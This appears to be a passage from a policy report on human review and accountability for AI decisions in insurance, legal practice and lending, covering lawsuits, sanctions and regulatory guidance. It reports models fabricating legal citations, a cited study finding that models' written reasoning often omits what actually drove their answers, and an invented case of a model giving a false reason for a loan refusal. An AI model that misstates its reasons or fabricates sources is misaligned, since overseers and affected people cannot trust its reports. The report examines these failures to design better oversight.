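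The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, applies to every type of insurance that states regulate. By April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. Under the bulletin, regulators expect decisions made or supported by AI to comply with existing insurance law, and expect insurers to document how they govern their AI systems. It doesn't create a right to human review. Insurers may match their controls to the risk, and should consider, among other factors, how involved humans are in the final decision. An insurer that removes the adjuster should therefore expect regulators to ask for stronger testing.

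Regulators can request an insurer's test results and audits, including those for systems it buys from other companies. The NAIC has developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to make these requests more uniform. The tool is a set of questionnaires for state examiners about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk, and what data the systems rely on. Twelve states agreed to pilot it in 2026. The tool helps examiners ask better questions but sets no maximum error rate for insurers. Examiners could learn a great deal by also requesting the outcomes of appeals, separated by whether the AI had recommended approval or refusal.

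### The nH Predict lawsuit

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin with a Medicare Advantage plan, went into hospital with a broken leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other members sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth.

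Their central allegation is that the companies used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to refuse care in nursing homes. According to Potter, the program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. He also cites reporting on internal naviHealth documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, they may have had the authority to depart from the prediction but a strong reason not to.

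People often quote the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals could have been nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the 90% figure is almost useless as a measure of the program's accuracy.

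UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but can't refuse one. Any case that may end in refusal goes to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. On this account, naviHealth already reserves refusals for the most qualified people. The parties dispute whether those doctors really made the decisions.

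No court has answered that question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the company may have broken its contract if a program made them instead. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the court avoided the federal law by separating the use of AI from the refusal of benefits. The court also excused the members from first completing Medicare's appeals process, because the delay could irreparably harm many patients.

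In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict program works and whether its makers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the company's internal AI review board and the pay and evaluation of the staff who recommend care. It doesn't cover the program's source code or data. Elkins expressly postponed deciding whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions.

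Her order cites a Senate investigation that reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase supports the members' suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the program caused it or that the extra refusals were wrong. Stricter doctors could have produced the same increase.

The members argue that they overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the claims review the company had promised (Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)). Under that argument, they wouldn't have to show that any particular refusal was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September (the court's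 *Minute Entry* (2026)).

Three days later, UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the members sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the members had until 31 December to request certification, and the case was to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Elkins has since asked both sides to propose new dates, so these dates may change.

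### A prediction is not a reading of the file

The case is weak evidence of how often language models make mistakes, because nH Predict, as Potter describes it, predicts a number from data on past patients. A retrieval system instead looks up Medicare's rules and the patient's notes, and works out whether the notes satisfy the rules.

Medicare pays for a nursing-home stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only there. Suppose similar patients stay for 17 days on average. On day 17, one patient has an infected wound that a nurse must treat daily, and another can walk and has a daughter at home to help. A prediction of 17 days may estimate the average very well, but it doesn't show whether either patient still meets these conditions. A language model could read about the wound in the patient's notes and apply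 the rule to it.

Neither kind of system can account for a fact that nobody recorded, such as the patient's daughter having moved away. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for deciding when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about support at home.

### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required approval in advance. According to Potter, it had fewer than 400,000 prior authorisations in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of prior authorisation, aided by AI, through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The test covers six states and a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, including knee arthroscopy for arthritis, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes.

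Technology companies run the reviews. Their software may help to determine that a request meets Medicare's rules, but CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision that a request does not meet them. After a rejection, the patient's doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence, or provide the service anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. A doctor who skips prior authorisation will have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it.

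WISeR therefore reserves refusals for people, but it also pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent spending. This gives the contractors an incentive to refuse, as a private insurer might have, even though the government itself doesn't profit in the same way. The clinician who refuses a request works for the company that benefits from the refusal. CMS can adjust the payments for quality, and it could also have clinicians with no stake in the savings audit refusals. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the tools work, and KFF reports that attempts to obtain information about them have led to litigation.

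### A coat paid for in three seconds

Automated claim payment is older than today's language models. In December 2016 the American insurer Lemonade received a claim from a customer in New York for a stolen coat worth $979. By the company's account, its claims bot, AI Jim, took three seconds to compare the claim with the policy, run 18 fraud checks, subtract the deductible and send payment instructions to the bank. No person took part in the decision to pay. The bot passed claims it couldn't settle to an employee.

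It is less clear who decided Lemonade's refusals. Before selling shares to the public in 2020, the company told investors that AI Jim paid or declined about a third of claims "without human intervention". A year later, after criticism of how it used AI to analyse customers' videos, it said it never let AI reject claims. Both statements can be true only if something other than AI was declining claims automatically, such as a fixed rule that rejects any loss smaller than the deductible.

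When software rejects a claim, the legal result can depend on the kind of software used. California's Act covers algorithms and similar tools as well as AI, and Georgia's law extends to "other software tools". A law that mentions only AI could allow an insurer to refuse claims automatically with older software, including software that applies an incorrectly written rule.

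## Personal sign-off in legal work

The legal profession holds a named lawyer responsible for every court filing and every piece of advice, whereas many insurance laws distinguish between refusals and approvals. Senior lawyers already sign work that trainees drafted, and the same rule applies when a language model writes the draft.

A lawyer who signs 50 filings without reading them is still responsible for all of them. Sign-off therefore only protects clients and courts before a filing goes out if the threat of blame makes lawyers check their work.

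### What the rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' association, issued the main American guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It isn't binding, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the duty of competence, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it, and verify its output to an appropriate degree. The duty of supervision requires managers to set policies on AI and train their staff. The duty of candour towards the court requires lawyers to check citations and arguments before filing, and to correct any false statement they have already made.

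How much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts might first compare its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves. If those summaries are accurate, the ABA doesn't necessarily expect a manual review of the rest. This is close to sampling, though the ABA doesn't specify how large the tested set must be. But lawyers may not leave AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims, because those tasks need a lawyer's own judgement.

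The leading English ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), concerned two cases in which lawyers had cited court decisions that didn't exist. In one, the solicitor had relied on the client's research. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments, before relying on it, whether they or someone else did the research.

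The court decided against contempt proceedings, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). But it told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands these duties, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so.

The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its February consultation, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed no further rules for statements of case, the documents in which each side sets out its claim or defence, as long as each one names the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for it.

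The Civil Justice Council takes a stricter view of witness statements. In October it recommended that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that AI did not generate or influence the content of their statements, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026). The Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), would require no declaration for uses such as transcription and spell-checking. The stricter rule makes sense because a lawyer can take responsibility for an argument but not for someone else's memory. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a criminal case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep", and a lawyer's signature could not have made that statement reliable evidence.

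Florida's 2026 court rule requires filings to include an explicit verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This may remind a busy lawyer to check, but someone who signs filings without reading them can do the same with the verification.

### What happens when lawyers skip the check

The best-known sanction case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and filed at least six decisions that it had invented. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

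Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that Castel punished them for the original mistake, for failing as gatekeepers and for "doubling down". They should have looked up each decision before filing and withdrawn the false ones as soon as anyone questioned them.

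A later New York case, described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, shows why courts expect lawyers to check every citation. A lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. This did not persuade the court, which imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes, many of which the lawyer had cited after learning of the problem. Even 99% accuracy would be too low without a check. If each citation independently had a 1% chance of being false, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one fake.

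Some penalties are now much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case over a lawyer's false AI citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, runs the main database of court decisions involving material that AI invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth by that date. At that pace the quarter would end at about 200, though the figure may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI, and thinks there aren't "that many cases,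 all things considered".

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because they omit the number of filings that lawyers wrote with AI and any fabrications that no court noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In the lawyers' cases, a professional who was answerable for the filing still let the error through.

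The British figures are smaller and less certain. Lee (2026) classes 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people or companies without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers. The list includes suspected and disputed errors, and Lee, a barrister, warns that it can't show which group makes more mistakes. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

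### Which errors need a lawyer

Invented citations are the easiest legal error to catch automatically. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Hicks distinguishes four kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A search of a case database |
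| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The argument gives up something the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The sanctioned lawyers mostly failed at the first task, which software can do more reliably than a tired person. Courts could run the same search on every filing as it arrives. That would protect courts from fake cases no matter who signed the filing, and leave lawyers more time for the second and fourth tasks.

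A search for cases would miss other fabrications, though. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Exposing that error required comparing the filing with the trial record.

Misdescribing a real case is harder to catch than inventing one. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief that attributed invented quotations to real decisions. When the lawyer learned that the quotations didn't exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had adopted rules on using AI and trained over 200 staff. The judge made him pay a $2,500 sanction himself but didn't penalise the firm. The firm appears to have done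 much of what the ABA asks of managers, but nobody compared the brief with the decisions it cited.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Many lawyers hoped that retrieval would solve the problem, since a tool that searches real cases should be less likely to invent them. The first careful test was *Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, published in 2025. In 2024 they put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned law that had changed, and some contained a false assumption that the tool was supposed to correct.

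The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting a hallucination when an answer was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval helped, but not nearly enough for a lawyer to file the results unchecked. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented an abortion-law standard as current although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The cited case was real, so confirming that it existed wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

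These rates are out of date because the products have changed since 2024. They also never measured errors in everyday use, since the researchers deliberately included difficult questions.

In a newer test built from real American cases, the legal AI company Harvey asked models to write briefs instead of short answers. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Because Harvey judged whole briefs, its results don't measure how far the Stanford rates have fallen. They do show that a brief can pass a check for fake cases and still harm the client.

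A lawyer who only skims the draft will probably miss an omitted argument, since nothing on the page looks wrong. According to Закон і Бізнес, Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, has warned that the greater danger is people gradually losing the ability to notice a machine's errors. If he's right, a signature will become weaker evidence of quality as lawyers draft less themselves.

### Garfield AI

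Garfield AI, an English firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, is testing how far sign-off can be separated from checking each document. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had approved the firm, calling it the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised. Philip Young, a former litigator, founded Garfield AI with the physicist Daniel Long. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that approval took eight months.

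The client uploads invoices and contracts. Garfield's system then writes letters to the debtor, prepares the court claim, and guides the client through the small claims process up to trial. At launch, Garfield charged £2 for a letter and £50 to file a claim, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*. Other law firms can offer the service, but 60% of the firms using it were chasing their own debts, Young says in Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*.

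The SRA imposed or accepted several limits. The system can't propose case law, which removes the best-known risk, that it will cite invented cases. This does little to limit its usefulness, since most small debt claims depend on a contract and an invoice. The system takes a step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

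Young planned to check every output at first and move to samples later. The SRA's announcement mentions only "greater oversight" of claims during the launch phase. It is unclear whether Garfield has since moved to samples, or how large they are.

If solicitors reviewed only a sample of documents, the client would be the only person to see most of them before they go out. Clients can catch some errors that a solicitor would miss, because they know whether the customer has already paid half the bill or complained about the work. But they usually can't tell whether a claim form contains the right legal grounds, so their approval can't replace a competent review.

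Clients have started more than 600 claims on Garfield's platform, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In June 2026 Garfield reported its first court victory, a £7,000 award to a freelancer whose hospitality client hadn't paid her. She used the system to write to the business and to prepare and issue the claim (Law Society of Ireland, *First litigation win for AI law firm*, 2026). Garfield instructed a barrister to represent her at the hearing (The Lawyer Portal, 2026). One victory is little evidence of the system's accuracy.

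### Does a £500 debt need a solicitor?

Requiring a solicitor to read every document may leave a small creditor with no help. Half an hour of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour would add £100 to the cost of recovering £500, and the winner of a small claim in England can seldom recover legal fees. Many creditors would write off the debt. Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive, made this access-to-justice argument when he approved of Garfield, saying that many people and small businesses struggle to get legal services.

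Suppose 1,000 businesses are each owed £500, and an AI system would recover the money for 600 of them working alone, or for 650 with a solicitor checking every claim. If the cost of the check made more than about 8% of the businesses drop their claims, fewer would be paid than if the AI system worked alone.

Some people would use an ordinary chatbot instead. Hicks notes that people often represent themselves with AI because they can't get a lawyer. Garfield's clients at least have a system that can't cite case law and a solicitor who answers for its failures.

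The main objection is that people who need legal help are badly placed to judge it. In the Quebec insurance study, the less knowledgeable participants were more satisfied with the AI's answers. In England, a business can usually claim interest on late payments from another business at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. If a system left out the interest on a £5,000 invoice that was a year overdue, the client would lose at least £400 and might still be happy with the £5,000. Worse, a system could wrongly tell a client that the deadline for suing had passed, and the client would drop the claim without any court seeing the mistake.

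This objection is a good reason to check the system, but not necessarily to have a solicitor read every file. Fixed rules can calculate interest and deadlines from the dates on the invoice. Solicitors can test the system on invented claims with known answers, including some that it should advise the client to drop. They can also check samples of its advice as well as its court documents. A solicitor could still read any claim in which the debtor disputes the bill.

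Debtors need protection too, and they never agreed to let a machine handle the claim. A business may forget that it promised a customer a discount and approve a claim for the full price. In England, a defendant who doesn't respond in time can lose by default, and the judgment can damage their credit record for six years. Cheap claims make it easier to recover money that is owed, but also to pursue people who owe nothing. Before filing, the system should at least ask the creditor about part payments, complaints and changes to the deal, and send doubtful cases to a solicitor.

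With those safeguards, the solicitor's signature on a small debt claim works as a guarantee, even if no solicitor has read the claim. The client knows who must put mistakes right, and the firm has a reason to test its system. The ABA's opinion probably wouldn't allow this where the system also gives advice, since lawyers can't leave advice to AI alone. The English approach is more sensible for debts of a few hundred pounds, where the firm or its insurer can repay a client's loss. It is harder to compensate a tenant who loses a home because the system left out a legal argument, so a solicitor should read a tenant's defence before it reaches the court.

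## Model validation and stated reasons in finance

When a bank lends money, regulators mostly supervise the bank and the models it uses, and let the bank decide whether an employee looks at each application. In most places, nobody needs a professional licence to refuse a car loan, whereas a solicitor is responsible for a court claim and a doctor for a prescription. Finance does license or register some individuals, including American stockbrokers, who must also pass exams, and people who arrange mortgages.

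Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, and a faulty score does damage across thousands of loans at once. Suppose a bank expects 3% of 10,000 borrowers to default and 4.5% do. That is 150 more defaults than expected, but an underwriter reviewing any one of the defaulted loans might find nothing wrong with it. The fault shows up only when someone compares predicted and actual defaults for the whole group.

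### How a bank controls a model

Banks call this work model risk management. For 15 years the main American guidance on it was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve, issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The main steps are much the same in both:

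1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks of each.
2. **Validation.** Experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data, normally before its first use, and compare its predictions with what really happened.
3. **Limits.** The bank keeps the model to the purpose it was built for, or does more analysis before extending it. A score built for car loans may not work for mortgages. If the bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, it can restrict its use or watch it more closely.
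4. **Monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still performs as customers, products and markets change. They adjust or rebuild it if its errors exceed a set threshold.
5. **Challenge.** Objective experts criticise the model throughout its life. They need the skill to find its faults, enough independence to report them, and the standing to get it changed.

The last step, like meaningful review, depends on competence and authority. But the challenger examines the model rather than individual decisions, so doing this thoroughly takes far less time than carefully reviewing every application.

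### What the 2026 revision leaves out

The new guidance is looser than the old. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and have it validated by people with some independence from its developers. The replacement sets no fixed interval, and under it the rigour of a validation matters more than which department does it. The agencies consider the new guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

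The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring and said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

The guidance can leave an entire automated lending decision uncovered. Suppose a lender's language model reads pay slips, and a fixed rule then refuses anyone whose debts are too high for their income. The guidance excludes the language model because it is generative and the rule because it is simple arithmetic, yet it still covers conventional credit scores, which banks have far more experience of testing. The agencies do expect a bank's own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on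 model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. Examiners may consider what would happen if a system failed, how much the bank lets it do, and how closely people oversee it. The sophistication of the technology matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

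Under the OCC's framework, uses with serious consequences may need more direct human oversight, but a bank doesn't need a person to review every loan refusal. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner can use it to ask why a bank lets a model refuse loans on its own, but can't fault the bank for not following it.

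Examiners are asking these questions more often. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that they had begun to ask about AI during routine inspections. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September.

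### The duty to give reasons

American law requires lenders to explain each refusal of credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually used.

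The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, stated in 2022 that lenders can't avoid this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason on the official sample form if that reason is inaccurate. Both statements were guidance, but the duty comes from the regulation.

With a traditional scorecard, the reasons come from the same arithmetic as the decision. An applicant who gets 20 of 60 possible points for payment history and 45 of 50 for length of employment has lost 40 points on the first and 5 on the second, so software can put payment history first in the letter.

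A language model doesn't record how much each factor contributed to its decision. When asked why it refused a loan, it writes a new explanation that fits the file and the refusal. The explanation may be right, but nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested models by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the test didn't involve loan files, but a lender would still need to run its own tests before trusting a model's account of its decisions.

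People can misstate their reasons too. A loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch can write "too much debt" on the form. But a lender can test a model's explanation by rerunning the model with different facts, and it can't test the officer's that way.

### A refused car loan

In this invented case, a lender's policy caps monthly debt payments, including the new loan, at 40% of monthly income before tax. Under the policy, freelance earnings count as income if tax returns show them for at least two years.

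A woman applies for a $20,000 car loan that would cost $400 a month. She earns a salary of $4,000 a month and another $1,000 from freelance work, with three years of tax returns to prove it. She already pays $1,300 a month on other debts. With the loan, her debt payments would total $1,700 of her $5,000 monthly income, or 34%, and the lender should approve it.

The system's search misses the applicant's tax returns, so it counts only her salary, calculates a ratio of 42.5%, and refuses the loan. The lender's software then prompts the language model to write the refusal letter. Her credit report shows one late card payment from three years ago, which doesn't count under the lending policy. The model gives it as the reason for the refusal because late payments are a common reason for refusing loans.

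The letter reads well and mentions a real entry in her file, but it gives the wrong reason. She could spend a year paying every bill on time, apply again, and get the same result. The lender could have discovered this by changing one fact at a time and running the application again:

| Change to the application | Debt payments as a share of income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | Refuse |
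| Remove the late payment | 42.5% | Refuse |
| Count the freelance income | 34% | Approve |
| Reduce the loan to $15,000 ($300 a month) | 40% | Approve |

The late payment made no difference. This kind of test can fail when an applicant breaks two rules, because correcting either one alone still results in a refusal, so the software has to try combinations. A language model may also give different answers to the same file, so the lender should run each version several times.

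In a safer design, the model extracts the applicant's income and debts, a fixed rule calculates the debt-to-income ratio, and software takes the reason from whichever rule she failed instead of asking the model for one. The letter would then state that her debts were too high for her income, which is the true reason for the refusal.

She still couldn't tell from this that the lender had overlooked her freelance work. If the letter included the income the lender had counted, $4,000 a month, she would see the mistake immediately. Regulation B doesn't generally require lenders to disclose that figure, but including it would cost almost nothing. It would give her practical recourse, meaning a way to have the decision explained, contested and corrected.

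### Brokers, Britain and Singapore

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. The *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms using AI agents consider where people should oversee them, how to track what they do, and how to restrict their actions. FINRA also warned in January that agents may exceed their authority and lack human judgement, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026).

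These are suggestions, but FINRA's rules on supervision are binding. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that these rules clearly cover an AI system once it can act rather than only draft text. Some FINRA rules require a person to review each item. For example, a qualified supervisor must generally approve an advertisement to retail investors before the firm uses it. However, firms can choose which trades to review based on risk.

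Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas. A lender can therefore automate a refusal under FCA rules, but must be able to show that it treats its customers fairly overall. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

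The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has written broader guidance than the American banking agencies have. Its guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Boards and senior managers must oversee the risks, and firms remain accountable for AI they buy from others. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

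The guidelines don't apply yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* says the provisions on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists testing, monitoring and change management among the draft life cycle controls. The measures that matter most for a system that keeps changing will therefore start a year after the others.

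Chambers' *Fintech 2026* reports that under MAS's draft, firms would rate the risk of each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity, and how much they rely on it. Reliance depends on how involved people are, so a bank that removed its loan reviewers would raise the system's risk rating. This is a sensible way to regulate the end of human review, because the bank would have to replace its reviewers with stronger controls elsewhere.

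Software that checks each action could replace human review. In July, MAS and a group of firms published a white paper proposing checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before it happens, since agents may work too fast for people to oversee (Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026)). For a loan, such a checkpoint could confirm that the amount is within the agent's limit. It would find the missing tax returns only if someone had also written a rule to look for them.

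| Regulator | Must a person check each decision? | What it expects of the firm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | No | Validation and monitoring of traditional models | Guidance that excludes generative AI |
| OCC | No, though serious uses may need closer oversight | Controls that match the consequences of failure | Framework for examiners |
| FINRA | For some items, such as most retail advertisements | A working system of supervision | Binding rules, with optional suggestions on AI |
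| FCA | No | Good customer outcomes and accountable managers | Binding rules that aren't specific to AI |
| MAS | No | Oversight by the board and controls in proportion to risk | Guidelines that start in 2027 and 2028 |

None of these regulators requires a person to check every loan refusal, although European lenders also face the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions.

### Validating a system that keeps changing

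Model validation developed around scoring models that might stay the same for years, but a retrieval system can change in a day. Last month's validation can become out of date when the lender edits its policy, someone alters how the software splits documents, or the supplier replaces the language model.

People usually reply that software engineers solved a similar problem long ago with regression tests and version control. A regression test reruns cases with known answers after every change to check whether the change broke anything. Version control records each version of the system, so the firm can see what changed and go back to an earlier version.

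The average score on such a test isn't enough. Suppose a lender has 1,000 test applications and its system gets 20 wrong. After an update, it gets 15 of those right but 15 others wrong. Its accuracy is still 98%, but 15 applications that it used to decide correctly are now decided wrongly. Someone should therefore look at every answer that changed.

Like a random audit, a test set of randomly chosen applications can miss a fault that affects few people, so the lender also needs to add cases deliberately, such as applicants with freelance income whose tax returns are in a separate file. The lender must also update the expected answers when its policy changes. If it raises the debt limit from 40% to 43%, a test applicant at 42.5% should now get the loan, and a system that still refuses is applying the old limit.

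A lender has less control over changes its supplier makes to a model. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but eventually retire it. The lender can negotiate for enough notice to run the old and new versions side by side on real applications. If it receives 2,000 applications a week and the versions disagree on 2%, underwriters have 40 cases to examine, which takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

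Good records also limit the damage when a test misses something. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report covers logging prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model a firm used and when. For a retrieval system, the lender should also record the versions of its policy, search index and fixed rules, and which documents the search returned. If the woman with the car loan complained, the lender could then find out why her tax returns were missing and look for everyone else affected by the same fault.

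Measuring outcomes is harder. A loan may take 18 months to go bad, and by then a lender that changes its model every six months would be moving to its fourth version. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is a form of the selective feedback described earlier.

This objection is weaker than it looks if the lender evaluates its lending policy separately from the system that applies it. Finding out whether the policy selects borrowers who repay can take years, but replacing the language model doesn't change the policy. Underwriters can find out within days whether the system applies the policy correctly, using the blind random checks described earlier. The sample must come from current applications, because an old test set won't contain the latest kind of forged pay slip.

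The separation does not hold when the policy leaves room for judgement. If it requires "stable employment" without defining it, one version of the model may accept a nurse who has worked for three agencies in two years, and the next may refuse her. Replacing the model then changes who gets a loan, and the lender would have to wait for repayments to learn whether the change was good. The lender can avoid this by defining the term in a rule that software can apply, or by sending those applications to an underwriter.

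## Who answers for a decision nobody reviewed

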